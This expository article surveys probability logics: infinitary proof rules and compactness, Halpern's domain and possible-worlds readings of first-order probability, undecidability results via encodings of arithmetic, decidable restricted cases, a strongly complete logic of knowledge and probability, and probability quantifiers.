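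The extra conclusion depends on which values probabilities can take. Lehmann and Magidor used all the nonstandard real numbers, which include positive numbers smaller than every εⁿ, such as ε raised to an infinite power. Then p₀ can have positive probability and the extra conclusion does not follow. Their models characterise system P.

### Infinite proofs and finite agents

No finite agent can write out a proof with infinitely many lines, so one may doubt that a system with infinitary rules describes reasoning at all. Rašković and colleagues concede that such rules may seem undesirable, especially to computer scientists, but reply that similar logics are decidable. Zhou's work supports this reply for type spaces, where an algorithm can determine whether any sentence is a theorem, and every theorem has a finite proof using the finitary rule. The same holds for arguments with finitely many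 premises.

The reply does not cover infinite sets of premises, which are the reason for having the infinitary rule. No algorithm can decide in general what follows from such a set, even when it is easy to check whether a given sentence is a premise. For any computer program, we can form a set of premises containing w(p) ≤ 1/n for each n such that the program is still running after n steps. If the program never stops, the premises entail w(p) = 0. If it stops, there are only finitely many bounds, and w(p) can be positive. An algorithm that recognised this entailment would therefore recognise which programs never stop, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no algorithm can.

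Strong completeness therefore guarantees that a proof exists, but not that an agent can find it. Agents seldom accept infinitely many premises one at a time, though. Cleo accepts every bound in the 1/n set for a single general reason, that the dart is equally likely to hit any point. From this she can show in a few lines of ordinary mathematics that all the premises of the infinitary rule hold. If probabilities are real numbers, it follows that she must give the midpoint probability 0.

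## Probability combined with quantifiers

Propositional logic treats "Tweety flies" as a single unit, so it cannot express "some bird flies". First-order logic applies predicates such as Bird and Fly to names like Tweety or to variables like x. Its quantifiers, ∀x ("for every x") and ∃x ("for some x"), range over a set of things called the domain. Kurt Gödel proved that first-order logic has a complete system of finitary rules, but adding probability generally makes such a system impossible, even a weakly complete one.

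### Two places to put the probability

Consider two statements:

- 90% of birds fly.
- The agent is 90% sure that Tweety flies.

In *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* (1990), Halpern showed that two kinds of probability statement need different kinds of model. The first kind is about proportions in a single world, so its model assigns probabilities to the things in the domain. The second is about an agent who does not know which world is actual, so its model assigns probabilities to possible worlds.

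In the domain reading, each thing in the domain has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The term w_x(φ) is the total weight of the things that satisfy φ as values of x, which is the probability that a thing drawn at random satisfies φ. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a vase contains five black and four white marbles of equal weight, so w_x(Black(x)) = 5/9. Two variables represent two independent draws, with the first marble put back before the second. The probability of drawing a black marble and then a white one, w_xy(Black(x) ∧ ¬Black(y)), is therefore 5/9 × 4/9 = 20/81.

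"90% of birds fly" becomes

w_x(Bird(x) ∧ Fly(x)) = 0.9·w_x(Bird(x)).

The material conditional would again give the wrong result, because Bird(x) → Fly(x) is true of everything that is not a bird.

In the possible-worlds reading, all worlds have the same domain, but a predicate can apply to different things in different worlds. The term w(φ) means the same as in the propositional logics, so "the agent is 90% sure that Tweety flies" is w(Fly(Tweety)) = 0.9. The order of w and a quantifier matters. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, w(∃x Wins(x)) = 1 is true, but ∃x w(Wins(x)) = 1 is false because each ticket has probability 0.01 of winning.

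Neither reading can replace the other. On the domain reading, w_x(Fly(Tweety)) is 1 if Tweety flies and 0 if not, because the draw of x doesn't affect whether Tweety flies. On the other reading, giving each bird probability 0.9 of flying does not express "90% of birds fly". An agent who thinks it 90% likely that all birds fly and 10% likely that none do gives each bird that probability, but is certain that the proportion is not 90%. Bacchus (2013) raised this difficulty with statistical statements as a limitation of Nilsson's logic in *On Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds*.

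Halpern also combined the two readings in one language, which can express "the agent is 80% sure that 90% of birds fly". In the combined models, an agent who is certain that 90% of birds fly need not be 90% sure that Tweety flies, because the agent may know that Tweety is one of the exceptions.

### Valid sentences that no program can list

Halpern's full languages also have variables for real numbers, with quantifiers over them, and allow addition and multiplication of probabilities.

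In a computable proof system, a program can check whether a given text is a proof. A program can therefore list all the theorems by checking every finite text in turn. If the system is sound and weakly complete, the theorems are exactly the valid sentences. So if no program can list the valid sentences, no computable system is both sound and weakly complete.

Abadi and Halpern (1994), in *Decidability and expressiveness for first-order logics of probability*, proved that this happens for both readings, even with a tiny vocabulary. One two-place predicate, such as "x knows y", is enough for the domain reading. One one-place predicate is enough for the possible-worlds reading. Neither result needs a sign for equality. The complexity is the same in both cases:

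| Quantifiers over real numbers | Models | Validity is as hard as deciding the truth of |
|---|---|---|
| yes | all | statements "for every collection of sets of whole numbers, …" (Π²₁-complete) |
| yes | countable only | all statements about whole numbers and sets of them (Π¹∞-complete) |
| no | all, or countable only | statements "for every set of whole numbers, …" (Π¹₁-complete) |

In the first row, the part after "for every collection" may quantify over numbers and sets of numbers. In the last row, the part after "for every set" may quantify only over numbers. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can list all and only the truths about adding and multiplying whole numbers, and all three rows describe harder problems.

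This is worse than the failure of compactness. Finitary systems fail on the 1/n set only because it is an infinite set of premises, and every valid sentence in its language still has a proof. Here, every sound computable system fails to prove some valid sentence.

The earlier method of proving weak completeness, which builds a finite model for each consistent sentence, also fails here. With U as the only predicate, a sentence can require that something has a positive probability of being U and that, for every such thing, another is half as likely to be U. Only an infinite domain can satisfy this sentence, because in a finite domain one of these things would be the least likely to be U.

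### How probabilities encode arithmetic

Speranski and Grefenshtein (2026), in *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability*, give a proof that shows where the difficulty comes from. For the possible-worlds reading with one predicate U, it runs in outline as follows:

1. Each thing d determines an event, the set of worlds where U is true of d. Quantifying over things therefore amounts to quantifying over events.
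2. A sentence can require some of the events to form an infinite grid of cells, where the cell in row i and column j has probability 1/(2ⁱ⁺¹ × 3ʲ⁺¹). No two cells have the same probability, so a cell's probability identifies it.
3. Row i represents the whole number i. Each row is half as probable as the one before, so "the next number" becomes "the row that is half as probable".
4. An event that contains some cells and not others represents a set of pairs of numbers. For every such set, some model has an event that represents it. Since a valid sentence is true in all models, its validity can encode a claim about every relation between whole numbers.
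5. Addition and multiplication are definable from "the next number" and one suitable relation, and a sentence can state which relations are suitable.

This already gives the last row of the table, without quantifiers over real numbers. Adding those quantifiers lets a formula quantify over sets of whole numbers, because a single real number can represent such a set through its binary digits. For example, 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16 represents the set {0, 2}, where 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 are the probabilities of rows 0, 1 and 2 of the grid. A model may also have uncountably many events outside the grid. Their probabilities form a collection of real numbers, and so represent a collection of sets of whole numbers, which leads to the first row of the table.

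Under the domain reading, a thing d determines the set of things y that d is related to by R, and the same construction works.

Abadi and Halpern's proofs relied on polynomials in probabilities. Speranski and Grefenshtein obtained the same lower bounds without addition or multiplication, using only the formulas w(φ) = w(ψ) and w(φ) ≤ a, where a is a variable for a real number. They express that y is half as probable as x by requiring two exclusive, equally likely events that are together as likely as x, one of which is as likely as y. The lower bounds therefore still apply when a language compares probabilities instead of calculating with them, and even a language whose only basic formulas are equalities between probabilities belongs in the last row of the table.

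### Smaller domains and simpler predicates

Complete axioms become possible again if the domain has at most n things, for some fixed n. For example, with three things and one one-place predicate, there are only 2³ = 8 kinds of world, so a model in the possible-worlds reading reduces to eight probabilities. Validity then becomes a question about real numbers, which Tarski's procedure can decide. Abadi and Halpern showed that both logics are decidable in this case. *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2010) reports that the axioms for probability on the domain become complete when we add axioms for equality and an axiom that there are at most n things.

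Bacchus objected that even when a domain is finite, there may be no fixed upper bound on its size. Requiring only that domains be finite does not make a complete proof system possible. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list the sentences valid in all finite domains, even in first-order logic without probability.

The domain reading is also decidable, and has complete axioms, if all predicates are one-place and there is no equality sign. If the only predicates are Bird and Fly, there are four kinds of thing. Things of the same kind satisfy the same formulas, so we can describe a model by giving the weight of each kind and saying which kinds exist.

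Adding equality undoes this, because w_y(y = x) is the weight of x, so sentences can distinguish things by their weights. Abadi and Halpern proved that even with no predicates other than equality, deciding validity is at least as hard as deciding which statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers are true.

Restricting the language to one-place predicates does not help under the possible-worlds reading. An object can satisfy a one-place predicate U at some worlds and not at others, so infinitely many objects can determine infinitely many different events.

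### A strongly complete logic with infinite proofs

The remaining way to regain completeness is to allow rules with infinitely many premises. As Speranski and Grefenshtein note, reasonable systems of this kind can handle only sets of sentences up to the complexity in the last row of the table, so the language cannot include quantifiers over real numbers.

*A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* adds quantifiers to Fagin and Halpern's logic of knowledge and probability, but replaces sums of probabilities with simple bounds wᵢ(φ) ≥ r, where r is a fraction. It also allows infinitely many agents and can express common knowledge, which means that everyone in a group knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Because common knowledge amounts to infinitely many claims, the logic has a separate infinitary rule for it.

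In its models, every state has the same domain, a name refers to the same thing at every state, and every sentence has a probability. Both of the first two conditions make familiar laws valid. Suppose "the tallest bird" could refer to different birds at different states. Ann might not know of any particular bird that it is the tallest, and yet know that the tallest bird is the tallest. A claim true of every x would then be false of something with a name. The fixed domain makes the Barcan formula valid:

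∀x Kᵢφ(x) → Kᵢ∀x φ(x).

If Ann knows of each thing that it flies, she knows that everything flies, because she knows which things there are.

The domain of the canonical model consists of the names and any other terms without variables. A maximal consistent set could contain ¬∀x Fly(x) and also Fly(t) for every such term t. Everything in the model would then fly, so ¬∀x Fly(x) would be false in it. To prevent this, the proof adds infinitely many new names to the language. Whenever the construction adds ¬∀x φ(x) to the set, it also adds ¬φ(c), where c is a name it has not yet used, called a witness.

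This step is always consistent. If the set so far proved φ(c), the proof would use no assumptions about c, so the set would also prove ∀x φ(x). The construction handles the infinitary rules as before.

The truth lemma then extends to quantifiers, because a state that contains ∀x φ(x) also contains φ(t) for every term t, and a state that does not contain ∀x φ(x) contains ¬φ(c) for some name c.

**Knowledge.** If a state T lacks Kᵢψ, the model needs a state that agent i considers possible at T and that contains ¬ψ. Because the domain is fixed, the new state's witnesses must be names already in use. The paper omits this step, but the Barcan formula justifies it. Let F be the conjunction of the finitely many sentences added to the new state so far, and suppose that no term could serve as a witness against ∀x φ(x). Then T contains Kᵢ(F → φ(t)) for every term t. Since T has witnesses of its own,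 it contains ∀x Kᵢ(F → φ(x)), and by the Barcan formula it also contains Kᵢ∀x(F → φ(x)). The new state therefore proves ∀x φ(x) and needs no witness against it.

The canonical model defines the probabilities at each state as in the propositional case. These probabilities need only be finitely additive, as Cleo's dart shows. She is certain of each point that the dart will miss it, and also certain that it will hit some point. The canonical model has only countably many terms, so countably many events of probability 0 cover an event of probability 1, which countable additivity rules out.

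The published rules are too strong for such models. They allow the infinitary step inside "Ann gives probability 1 to …", which is sound only if probabilities add up over infinitely many events. The rules therefore refute Ann's earlier beliefs that Bob gives rain a probability below 0.7 but at least r for every r below 0.7, although such a model satisfies these beliefs. The soundness proof wrongly assumes that if infinitely many events each have probability 1, they also have probability 1 jointly. The completeness proof needs the infinitary step only inside knowledge operators, so restricting the step to those operators restores soundness and keeps strong completeness.

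The paper also covers agents who assign probability zero to anything they know to be false. For these agents, it adds Fagin and Halpern's consistency axiom and restricts each agent's sample space in the canonical model to the states the agent considers possible. The axiom ensures that discarding the other states does not change any sentence's probability.

### Quantifiers that are themselves probabilities

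Douglas Hoover in 1978 and Jerome Keisler in 1985 studied languages with probability quantifiers. Hoover's logic replaces ∀ and ∃ with these quantifiers, in formulas such as w_x(φ) ≥ r, which means "at least a proportion r of things satisfy φ".

When probability is spread continuously over a domain, such as the points of a line, the set of pairs (x, y) that stand in some relation may have a probability even though the set of x that stand in that relation to some y has none. Halpern's logics avoid this problem by giving positive weight to only countably many things, with weights that add up to 1. Hoover's logic has the advantage of allowing more general measures, but it cannot distinguish a property that nothing has from one that has probability 0. Validity in Hoover's logic is also Π¹₁-complete, so it has a complete system only with infinitary rules.

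Rutger Kuyper and Sebastiaan Terwijn kept the usual meaning of ∃ but took "for every x" to mean "for every x in some set of probability at least 1 − ε". If ε is 0, a program can list the valid sentences. If ε is any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, validity is at least as hard as in the last row of the table. Yang (2014) found in *Computabilities of Validity and Satisfiability in Probability Logics* that the two cases are equally hard on finite domains. In both, a program can list the sentences that fail in some finite domain, but no program can list those that hold in every finite domain.
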